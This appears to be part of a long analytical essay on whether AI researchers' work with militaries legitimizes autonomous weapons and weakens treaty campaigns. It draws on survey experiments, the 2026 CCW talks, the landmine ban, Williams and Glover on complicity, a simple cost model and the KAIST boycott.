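Schwarz follows the debate after Arkin in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). Arkin was concerned with civilians, but some later philosophers who favour autonomous weapons are more concerned with the people who would otherwise do the killing. Eric Riesen argued in 2022 that such weapons would protect soldiers from psychological and moral harm as well as injury. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argued in the same year that it is ethically imperative to replace soldiers with machines that can't suffer trauma.

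Schwarz objects that these writers treat the damage to the killer as the moral problem and lose sight of the person killed. Her examples show how far the moral question can shift within a small academic literature, but they don't show that soldiers or the public have adopted Riesen's view. She chose the examples because she disagrees with them, and she cites other philosophers who still worry that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did.

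The book's editors, Bächle and Bareis, make the normalization claim more generally, writing that "ethical discourses co-create the realities of their object". This is plausible, since people who debate the ethics of a fully autonomous weapon tend to talk as if it existed. But campaigners who warn about killer robots do the same, so researchers who work with militaries would not be the only ones responsible for making the weapons seem real.

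### Borrowed words for safety

Arkin's critics mostly accept that he tried to make robots obey the law. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a different complaint, that AI companies and safety organisations have taken respected terms from safety engineering and given them weaker meanings. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism".

One example is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators or other public bodies first decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then show that the system meets that limit. According to Khlaaf and West, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set that limit, so the company is choosing the standard it will have to meet.

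Engineers also set numerical safety targets. At the strictest of the four safety levels that Khlaaf and West describe, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in every ten. AI companies have instead proposed to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying how unlikely a catastrophe must be or exactly what would count as one. Khlaaf and West consider these dangers speculative, but readers who take them more seriously have even more reason to want numerical targets.

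The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. Security specialists use the term for a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. A model can pass such a test and still be useless for identifying targets in the confusion of battle. Khlaaf and West compare general AI tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation authorities approve a particular design against specific requirements.

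An official responsible for managing risk may see the familiar words, assume they have their usual meaning, and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and West criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate general-purpose AI models, for testing what models could do instead of applying established safety methods. They add that a unit devoted to rapid experiments then replaced it. It is plausible that familiar terms could mislead an official in this way, but there is so far no documented case, and Khlaaf and West do not identify one.

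Khlaaf and West call for stricter safety engineering of military AI, so this criticism is not an argument that researchers should abstain from military work. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Pentagon to keep its existing standards and test each system for the job it will do. They describe the purpose of testing military technology as preventing casualties while maximising the destruction of intended enemies within the law. Somebody has to do these tests, and some of the testers will need access to military systems.

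The AI Now Institute, where both of them work, goes further in a post on AI-enabled weapons. It argues that the lack of evidence for these systems' safety supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing provides enough assurance.

Arkin disagrees with AI Now about a great deal, but he supported a moratorium on similar terms. Neither objection would apply once the weapons were shown to be reliable, whereas campaigners for a ban would still object. Researchers who object only that the weapons are unreliable may therefore be making a case for more reliable weapons.

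### "One small problem"

Military funders can also make use of researchers' criticism. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals and read some of them closely. They kept finding what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which the Pentagon praises a technique, admits that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. In a 2021 call, for example, the Pentagon praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) at chess and Go, but doubted that the technique would work on practical problems.

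If Widder and colleagues are right, a safety researcher who hopes to stop the Pentagon from building a military system by showing that it is fragile is more likely to prompt it to fund research into fragility. A DARPA call from 2022 described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". On that view, a researcher who makes a system more trustworthy removes an obstacle to using it.

Widder and colleagues call the relationship between researchers and the military "mutual enlistment" because each influences the other's research priorities. For example, when a new technique became fashionable in universities, it soon appeared in the Pentagon's calls for research proposals.

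Their documents also support a kinder interpretation, that technical criticism restrained the Pentagon for a time. In 2017 and 2018, calls for proposals cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several excluded work that used it. By the early 2020s, the calls described AI as inevitable but still noted many of the same flaws. The restraint may have ended because the technology improved, because rivals were using it or because researchers wanted the money, but the calls can't show which.

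They also can't show what researchers did with the grants or whether anyone came to see weapons differently. Widder and colleagues present their reading as indicative and say that studying the contracts would deepen it.

### Do claims of precision change people's minds?

If calling weapons safer makes them more acceptable, telling people that an autonomous weapon is accurate should raise support for it. Survey experiments have tested this prediction more directly than any historical case could.

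In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz thought such figures were misleading because people had answered without any context. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two experiments that gave Americans more context. They became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to support using them when this would protect American troops.

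Neither of these arguments has to come from a safety researcher. A general can warn about rivals or promise to protect soldiers, and the public will probably find the general more convincing than a researcher on both subjects.

Accuracy is different because safety researchers study it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and colleagues, 2024) tested three worries in a large sample of Americans: that autonomous weapons might make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more or less prone to error than human-controlled ones. The study found limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

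The promise of precision seems to change opinion, at least among Americans in survey experiments. This is the best evidence for the critics' view that safety work can make autonomous weapons more acceptable. But the researchers simply told participants how the weapon would perform or what it would achieve. Outside a survey, somebody has to vouch for a weapon's accuracy, and people may not believe them.

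The experiments also measure what people think just after reading a few sentences, whereas normalization takes years. A person who prefers the more accurate of two weapons may still want a treaty that bans it. Support that depends on accuracy can also fall. If an independent tester found that an autonomous weapon made more mistakes than a human operator, publishing the result should turn people against the weapon.

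### Rules that critics can use

Defenders of engagement argue that published standards give critics something to hold a military to. Critics can then say that the military has broken its own rule, which officials find harder to dismiss than the complaint that a weapon is frightening or wrong.

Khlaaf and West's own work is a good example because it judges the Pentagon's AI projects against safety standards that the military itself adopted. Their criticism would be much weaker without those standards. They also quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial AI models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Someone inside the armed forces could give this warning without opposing military AI in general.

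A rule helps critics only if they can tell when someone has broken it. The standard "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" gave the psychologists at Guantánamo almost no grounds for refusing anything. Jochnick and Normand make a similar complaint about military necessity. An army can nearly always claim that an attack was necessary, so a law that allows whatever is necessary protects the army more than its victims.

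By this measure, the 2018 American paper contains one promising rule. It quotes a Pentagon directive that requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, or to stop or get a human operator's input before continuing. A tester could check this, and a log of the weapon's decisions could prove that it had kept attacking for too long. But the AI Now Institute points out that companies keep their models secret and militaries classify how they use them. Unless someone outside the chain of command can read the log, the public will know about the rule without knowing whether the weapon complied.

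## Whether expert involvement weakens campaigns to ban autonomous weapons

Even if autonomous weapons come to seem ordinary, experts who work with militaries harm the campaign for a treaty only if governments agree to less than they otherwise would.

Expert involvement could weaken campaigns for a ban in three main ways. Voters and officials might stop asking for a treaty once armed forces adopt voluntary rules that experts helped to write. Researchers who might have testified for a ban might instead keep quiet or contradict colleagues who do testify. Governments that dislike the treaty talks might prefer to discuss responsible military AI in other forums, which look more serious when respected experts attend.

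### Do voluntary rules reduce demand for law?

The best evidence on voluntary rules comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by restraining themselves a little. They surveyed 2,374 people linked to the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition, 1,708 American adults, and 1,531 government officials in two samples.

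The surveys covered six possible laws, including bans on selling bluefin tuna and on plastic food containers. Respondents first said whether they wanted a law. Malhotra and colleagues then asked them to suppose that companies had taken voluntary steps, and asked about the law again. In these scenarios, either all or half of the companies took part, and the steps were either demanding or modest. Tuna fleets, for example, would stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where the fish live.

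The table shows how much activists' support for a law fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover the first, second and third issues each person considered.

| Voluntary steps | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, demanding | 20–21 | 17–19 |
| All companies, modest | 13–16 | 10–13 |
| Half the companies, demanding | 2–3 | 1 |
| Half the companies, modest | 1–3 | About 0 |

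Modest steps by companies also lowered support for regulation among ordinary voters and officials. In Malhotra's (2019) simulations, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all took modest steps, and 4% when all took demanding ones. He concluded that greenwashing by a whole industry may work.

In the first scenario that Audubon affiliates saw, steps by half the companies lowered support by 6 to 8 points, and steps by all of them lowered it by 17 to 19. The gap may be smaller in real life, because each respondent considered both versions, which encouraged them to compare the two.

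These people were not necessarily making a mistake. If every fleet stays out of 40% of the tuna's waters, a ban would achieve less than it would have otherwise. But Malhotra and colleagues told respondents to assume that the companies kept their promises, whereas real voters have to guess whether companies will.

The experiments also suggest that experts matter less to this effect than critics fear. A safety researcher who helps write voluntary rules would mostly make them more demanding. Among Audubon affiliates, demanding steps by all companies lowered support for a law by only 4 to 7 points more than modest steps. Most of the effect came from everyone taking part, which depends on governments and companies. Experts might have a larger effect by persuading people that the promises are sincere, but the experiments did not test that.

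### When the regulated body is an army

In treaty talks, all the world's armed forces together are the equivalent of a whole industry. A code that only the United States and its allies follow is like a promise by half the companies, so it should do little to reduce demand for a treaty. The 11 guiding principles that CCW members adopted by consensus in 2019 are the closest thing to modest steps by everyone.

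By 2023 the talks had made little progress since those principles, according to *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The experiments give reason to expect this, but the same thing would happen if a few powerful states had never wanted a treaty.

Voluntary rules may do more to discourage a law in Congress than a treaty in Geneva. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons applies to all American forces, so a voter or legislator could reasonably feel that the whole "industry" has already acted. The officials in the experiments also resemble members of Congress more than diplomats, although at least three-quarters of them worked in local government.

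Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether an army keeps its promises. This could make people distrust voluntary rules and keep demanding a law, or it could let an army take credit for rules it ignores.

Governments can also withdraw voluntary rules easily. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's reporting, described a memorandum that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Biden administration's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. By late September the government had not published a new version. An American who had stopped asking for a law because of the 2023 directive could not be sure its safeguards would last.

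In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms that face no active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists gain as a result. This may not be a reason to accept voluntary rules from armies. No authority regulates them either, but they have no customers to lose, so researchers and companies would have to do the boycotting. The Star Wars pledge had little detectable effect on that programme's supply of scientists.

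### Have the experts fallen silent?

Prominent AI researchers are still campaigning for a treaty. Max Tegmark, a machine learning specialist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), the institute sponsored a forum in New York that September with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty in November.

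Some researchers have also used military forums to argue for binding law. Opinio Juris reported that Stuart Russell, a leading AI scholar, told a 2023 summit on responsible military AI that the evidence suggested armed forces would not use AI responsibly, at least in the near future. He said governments therefore needed to think about binding international rules. Elke Schwarz, who has criticised the idea that precise drones make war more humane, told the same summit that responsibility should include deciding when not to use AI.

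These examples show that the campaign still has experts, but not how many it has lost. A researcher who turns down an invitation to testify because of a Pentagon contract leaves no public record. One way to look for such losses, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to list the scientists who supported a ban in the mid-2010s, find out which of them later took military money, and compare what the two groups have said since.

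Experts might also weaken the campaign by disagreeing in public. In 2014, near the start of the CCW talks, delegates heard Ronald Arkin, who had military funding, debate Noel Sharkey. A diplomat who wanted to delay could conclude from the debate that the science was unsettled. But they disagreed about what robots might one day do, and the diplomat would have had grounds for uncertainty even if Arkin had not taken part. Arkin would be to blame only if he overstated his case, or if delegates gave it more weight than it deserved because of who he was.

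### Summits, declarations and a commission

The main alternative to the treaty talks is a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023 for governments, armed forces, companies, researchers and campaigners. They did not invite Russia. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action.

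The United States used the summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep its uses lawful. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The Dutch government also set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose members include academics and former officials. In September 2025 the commission published a report urging governments and developers to build responsibility into military AI from the design stage on. The commission relies more on experts' standing than the summits do, because it can only persuade.

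A post on Opinio Juris argued against this approach soon after the first summit. It argued that the word "responsible" is so vague that each government can define it to suit itself. A government that does not want legal obligations can therefore endorse a declaration and still "appear as though they are doing something". The post quoted the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who had called the concept "more or less an empty shell". It also criticized officials at the summit for presenting only some states' military AI as responsible, which it said encourages rivalry.

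Defenders reply that these forums reach governments that would refuse to join a treaty, and that a promise to test weapons is better than none. The forums also cover uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss, such as software that recommends targets to a human officer, who then decides whether to attack.

The reply depends on the idea that a forum with very modest demands will keep the great powers involved. It was strongest in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed the call to action, but it has weakened since. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the attending states signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

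There is little evidence that the summits drew any state away from a treaty. The Netherlands hosted the first summit and later chaired the CCW group that drafted the elements of a possible treaty. Austria and Belgium endorsed the American declaration and later joined the proposal to start treaty negotiations. Soon after the first summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on binding rules. At the first summit, an executive of the arms manufacturer Saab said that the laws of war were "not precise enough" and asked governments for more guidance.

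Support for treaty negotiations also rose as the forums grew, though it would be expected to stall if the forums were replacing a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW group's draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. Support might have risen even faster without the summits, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

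### How the talks of 2026 ended

The draft became weaker soon after more than 70 states had backed it. In 2023 CCW members had told a group of government experts to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced successive versions from 2024, and the group met in September 2026 to finish its work.

According to Tan, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day of that meeting. They cut requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a human review AI-chosen military targets before an attack. They made the changes in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI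 safeguards* (2026) also reported that the two countries had forced the removal of human review.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign also told Newsweek that 130 countries worldwide supported such rules and only about a dozen opposed them. The CCW has 128 members, so the 130 must include states outside it.

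Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting closely. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week. Then the wording changed repeatedly:

- By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
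- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said that the instrument would be binding.
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

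Russia had reportedly objected to every word removed in the last change, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold is probably somewhat sympathetic to the majority, writing in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

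States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. In The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Both could be right, because a binding protocol is still possible but Russia or the United States can block it again.

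### How much could experts have changed?

Experts' work with militaries probably explains very little of this outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that any country can block an agreement in the CCW. Russia objected to the decisive wording, and nobody has suggested that it did so because respected safety researchers had made the Pentagon's weapons look acceptable.

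An invented example shows how much the consensus rule matters. Suppose experts' involvement halved the chance that the United States would support binding negotiations, from 20% to 10%. If Russia had a 90% chance of blocking the negotiations whatever the United States did, the chance of success fell from 2% to 1%. If American support would have isolated Russia enough to reduce its chance of blocking them to 70%, the chance of success fell from 6% to 3%. Even a large effect on American support would therefore have lowered the chance of success by no more than three percentage points, and these figures ignore every other state that might have objected.

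There is also little sign that the experts changed the US position. American diplomats were already arguing against a ban in 2018, years before the first REAIM summit. On the opening day of the conference, Le Poidevin reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations. Both make and sell many weapons and want to develop new ones without restrictions, which is a simpler motive than trust in safety research.

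The deletions in September are more telling, because the text was not yet legally binding and American officials still helped to remove its promise that weapons would be predictable and reliable. If they had relied on safety research to argue that a treaty was unnecessary, they should have been happy to leave the promise in, because researchers could help them fulfil it. Officials might still praise safety research in public while avoiding any commitment to it abroad, but neither Løvold nor ABC News reported that any delegation cited researchers' safeguards as a reason to reject a treaty.

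It is easier to imagine expert involvement having some effect on smaller states. A government with no strong view may listen to its allies, who may sound more convincing if they can cite ethics principles and famous advisers. Such a government could have stayed out of the 98. That choice would have made no difference in November, because the majority was already large and still could not outvote Russia.

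Leaving the CCW could make a difference for campaigners. The Express Tribune reported that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework. The UN General Assembly, for example, decides by vote, and according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a large majority there has already supported a resolution on the subject. Supporting a resolution does not commit a government to signing a treaty.

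In a process without a veto, Russia and the United States could refuse to join but could not block a treaty among the others. The treaty's strength would depend on states such as American allies that are developing autonomous weapons but also face public pressure to restrict them. Reassuring voluntary rules, endorsed by respected experts, might persuade some of these governments to stay out or to insist on exceptions. The critics' argument about prohibition is a weak explanation of what happened in Geneva, but it could matter more in the next negotiations.

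### The generals who opposed landmines

People who work with the military can also help a campaign for a ban. On 3 April 1996, the New York Times carried a full-page open letter in which 15 retired senior American officers urged President Bill Clinton to support a ban on anti-personnel landmines. They called the ban "humane and militarily responsible". The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which helped found the campaign against mines, organised the letter.

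The main argument for keeping mines was that soldiers needed them. Bishops and surgeons could describe what mines did to children, but the generals who supported a ban were better able to say whether an army could fight without mines. The generals' support was also more persuasive because it was unexpected. A scientist who had boycotted military work could not have earned the same credibility, because it came from a career in the armed forces.

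The diplomacy of 1996 also resembles that of 2026. In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 1997.

The generals' letter failed to persuade Clinton, who did not sign the treaty, mainly because the Pentagon wanted to keep mines in Korea. Hundreds of organisations, the Red Cross, several governments and Princess Diana also campaigned for the ban. The letter probably made it harder for officials elsewhere to dismiss a ban as naive, but it is impossible to say whether any state signed because of it.

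AI researchers who work with the military do not seem to have written a comparable letter for a ban on autonomous weapons. Russell may come closest, since DARPA has funded some of his research at Berkeley and he has spent years calling for binding limits. But he is known as a textbook author and a critic of unsafe AI, and few people would think of him as a weapons insider. Arkin had closer military ties and supported a moratorium, but he thought a ban was premature. The Express Tribune did not name the former officials in its report, and they wanted negotiations outside the CCW, which is not quite the same as wanting a ban.

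The generals were also retired, an advantage most AI researchers lack. A researcher who depends on the Pentagon for funding takes a greater risk by signing such a letter, and one with a security clearance may need permission to publish what they know. Either could still follow the generals' example after leaving the work.

AI researchers' testimony would also have to differ from that of generals. A general can say that the army would manage without a weapon, while an AI researcher is more likely to know that the weapon fails in unfamiliar conditions. The Pentagon may respond to a warning about such failures by paying someone to fix them. To help a campaign for a permanent ban, researchers with inside knowledge would have to identify problems that better engineering is unlikely to solve, such as the risk that two opposing autonomous forces escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene.

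## The reply that refusing only leaves the field to others

The main reply to the legitimization argument is that somebody else will do the military work a researcher refuses. Another part of the reply is that a researcher who refuses all military work will never gain the inside knowledge that made the generals' letter on landmines persuasive.

Armed forces have the money and the motive to build AI no matter who stays away. If the most careful researchers refuse, the Pentagon can hire less careful ones or leave the testing to the contractor that built the system. The weapon then enters service at about the same time and fails more often. AE Studio gave critics of AICRAFT a short version of this reply. The reply is stronger because the people most worried about a weapon are the most likely to turn the job down, which leaves candidates who worry less than the average researcher. It also applies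 to reputation, since a replacement may also have a doctorate and a famous university behind them, and the programme would then look as respectable as before.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973) described nearly the same job offer in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife's job is putting the whole family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work regardless. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more zealously. Alarm about that man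 is one reason he wants to help George.

Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences, would have to say that George should obviously take the job. He expected many readers to doubt that this answer was even right. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams called "negative responsibility". This leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, which Williams connected with integrity.

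The example shows that someone can be certain of being replaced and still have a reason to refuse. It doesn't show that George ought to refuse, and it isn't an argument about legitimization, since his reason would be just as good if nobody ever learned where he worked. Williams distrusted the kind of effect on which the legitimization argument depends, and critics of military engagement should take his doubts seriously. He noted that a utilitarian might count the effect on "others who might know of his decision", but thought that guesses about such effects are usually very uncertain, and that people accept weak ones when they lead to the respectable answer.

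### Glover on side effects

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would do the work if he didn't. Glover observed that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could say the same. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from them, but anyone who thinks that consequences settle what we should do will find it hard to refute.

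Glover did think so, and he looked for the answer in consequences that the scientist had left out. The scientist might do something more useful with their time. Taking the job might also raise the standing of weapons research among colleagues who know and respect the scientist, which is the legitimization argument applied to one person's choice.

One could object that anyone who took the job would raise its standing in the same way. Glover answered that a principled refusal can still do good. If the scientist accepts, the rejected candidates will complain about the job market and do nothing to discredit weapons research. If the scientist refuses on moral grounds, the refusal may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and the scientist can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

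Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly, but not slowly enough to get fired. He warned that this scientist would have to deceive colleagues every day and might find it hard not to deceive people outside the laboratory too.

But Glover admitted that side effects would not always favour refusal. A scientist with little standing, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but most people's refusals attract far less interest. George is poor, unknown and short of offers, so he is close to the kind of person whose excuse Glover would accept. A leading AI safety researcher usually has other offers, and many colleagues would notice their choice.

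The two philosophers disagree about someone who counts all the side effects, finds that they favour acceptance, and still refuses. Glover named this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that such a person keeps clean hands but others will probably suffer for it. Williams had already considered the charge of self-indulgence and thought it missed the point. He argued that a person's horror at a job is partly a judgment that the job is wrong, and that to treat it as mere discomfort is to lose touch with one's own morality. Glover replied that people can examine a moral feeling, find that it conflicts with their other moral feelings, and set it aside without losing their integrity. He added that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the decision mistaken.

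Evidence about militaries cannot settle that dispute, but it could help assess Glover's side effects by showing how much standing a scientist lends and whether a replacement would lend as much.

### A simple model

Suppose a respected researcher is deciding whether to join a military programme. Five quantities matter, and all except the probability *r* and the share *q* measure harm in the same units. (Here *q* has a different meaning from the one it had in the example about the legislator.)

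- *r* is the chance that someone else takes the job if she refuses.
- *d* is the safety gained because she is more careful than the replacement.
- *v* is the harm that leaving the job vacant would have prevented.
- *L* is the harm done by the legitimacy she lends.
- *q* is the share of that legitimacy a replacement would also lend.

If someone would have replaced her, joining gains *d* in safety and adds only the legitimacy that the replacement would not have lent, which costs *L*(1 − *q*). If the job would have stayed vacant, joining costs *v* and the whole of *L*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the net benefit of joining:

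*rd* − (1 − *r*)*v* − *L*(1 − *rq*).

This example uses *d* = 2, *v* = 5 and *L* = 3. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the five quantities.

| Chance of replacement (*r*) | Replacement lends 20% of the legitimacy (*q* = 0.2) | Replacement lends 80% (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −3.44 | −2.36 |
| 0.9 | −1.16 | +0.46 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | +1.40 |

If there is a 90% chance that someone would replace her, she should join if the replacement would lend most of the same legitimacy and refuse if the replacement would lend little. The answer changes when *q* is about 0.63. When *q* is 0.2, joining does net harm even if someone is certain to take her place.

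The reply works better against the objection that the work itself does harm than against the legitimization argument. Critics who object only to the targeting software being written have to admit that someone will write it anyway. But those who object to a famous sceptic's name appearing beside it can point out that there are few famous sceptics, so one who refuses may not be replaceable.

In the example about the legislator, her estimate that the programme was sound rose only about 8% as much when an enthusiast joined as when a selective sceptic did. If the harm from legitimacy is proportional to that rise, *q* would be about 0.08 if an enthusiast replaced the sceptic and nearly 1 if another well-known sceptic did.

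The critics' argument still requires *L* to be fairly large. With a 90% chance of replacement and *q* at 0.2, joining is worthwhile if *L* is below about 1.6, which is somewhat less than the safety gained. The experiments on endorsements found modest effects that often faded, so *L* could well be small for a researcher whose name nobody keeps repeating.

George would make the laboratory less dangerous by lacking zeal, whereas a safety researcher is supposed to do the job well. If her work makes a weapon reliable enough to use far more often, *d* may be negative. But if the vacant job is a tester's and the military would field the weapon untested, *v* is negative. The formula leaves out the good that Glover expected from a public refusal, which would count against joining.

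### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, held an opening ceremony for a defence AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The company's chief executive spoke of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". Fortune (2018) reported that local media had described plans for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

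More than 50 AI researchers from other institutions, including Geoffrey Hinton, announced in April that they would stop all collaboration with KAIST until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president did so almost at once, in nearly the same words, according to the Taipei Times (2018). On 9 April, five days after the date set for releasing the researchers' letter, Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reported that the signatories, by then 56, had ended the boycott.

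KAIST clearly cared about its reputation. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that the university had removed news of the opening ceremony from its website for unknown reasons and had begun calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm".

But KAIST also said during the boycott that it would continue its work with Hanwha. The centre's four main tasks were an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training aircrew and an object-tracking technique. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organised the boycott, had been told that the centre had four autonomous weapons projects, one of them a submarine. These may have been the same four projects, described differently. If so, the president could give the assurance without cancelling any of them.

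The university's military ties grew afterwards. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* records an agreement with the South Korean navy in May 2018, six weeks after the boycott ended. It also lists an army AI centre in 2019 and a laboratory for unmanned swarms in 2021. In May 2023 the army opened a research centre on campus, which KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023) described as the first military organisation inside a civilian research or educational institution in the country.

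Hanwha Systems also kept KAIST as a partner. In August 2020 it signed a three-year agreement to support research at KAIST's graduate school of AI and favour the school's students for internships and jobs, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In July 2025 it signed another agreement with KAIST, Seoul National University and other partners. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* reported plans for AI that would analyse threats in real time and help commanders select weapons.

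By 2026 the Hanwha group was advertising the sort of weapon the signatories had feared. Its aerospace company, which is separate from Hanwha Systems, presented a loitering weapon, which circles while it looks for a target. Digital Today's *Hanwha presents localisation model for Saudi Vision 2030 defense drive* (2026) said that AI "independently reconnoitres, identifies and strikes targets", but not whether a person has to approve the strike. A project official told the defence publisher Janes that work had begun in 2024 and should finish in 2029. Nothing public links KAIST to this weapon, so it is not evidence that the university broke its promise.

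Walsh would probably not have objected to some of Hanwha Systems' other work. When the boycott ended, he said that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot". The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Unveils Full Lineup of AI-Based Unmanned Maritime Systems* reported that in August 2026 the company demonstrated unmanned vessels for finding sea mines, though one of them was also a combat vessel.

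The boycott shows that respected researchers can extract a promise by threatening to withhold something a weapons company can't supply, in this case the goodwill of foreign scientists. It is weaker evidence that anyone can change what gets built. KAIST denied ever having planned autonomous weapons, and nobody seems to have arranged for outsiders to check. The case also doesn't directly test whether others would replace those who refuse, because KAIST never left the partnership. If it had, Hanwha could probably have turned to the other universities it later recruited.

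### Doctors and lethal injection

Doctors' refusals to take part in executions are a better test of whether others replace those who refuse, because two American states lost their anaesthesiologists in the same year, with very different results.

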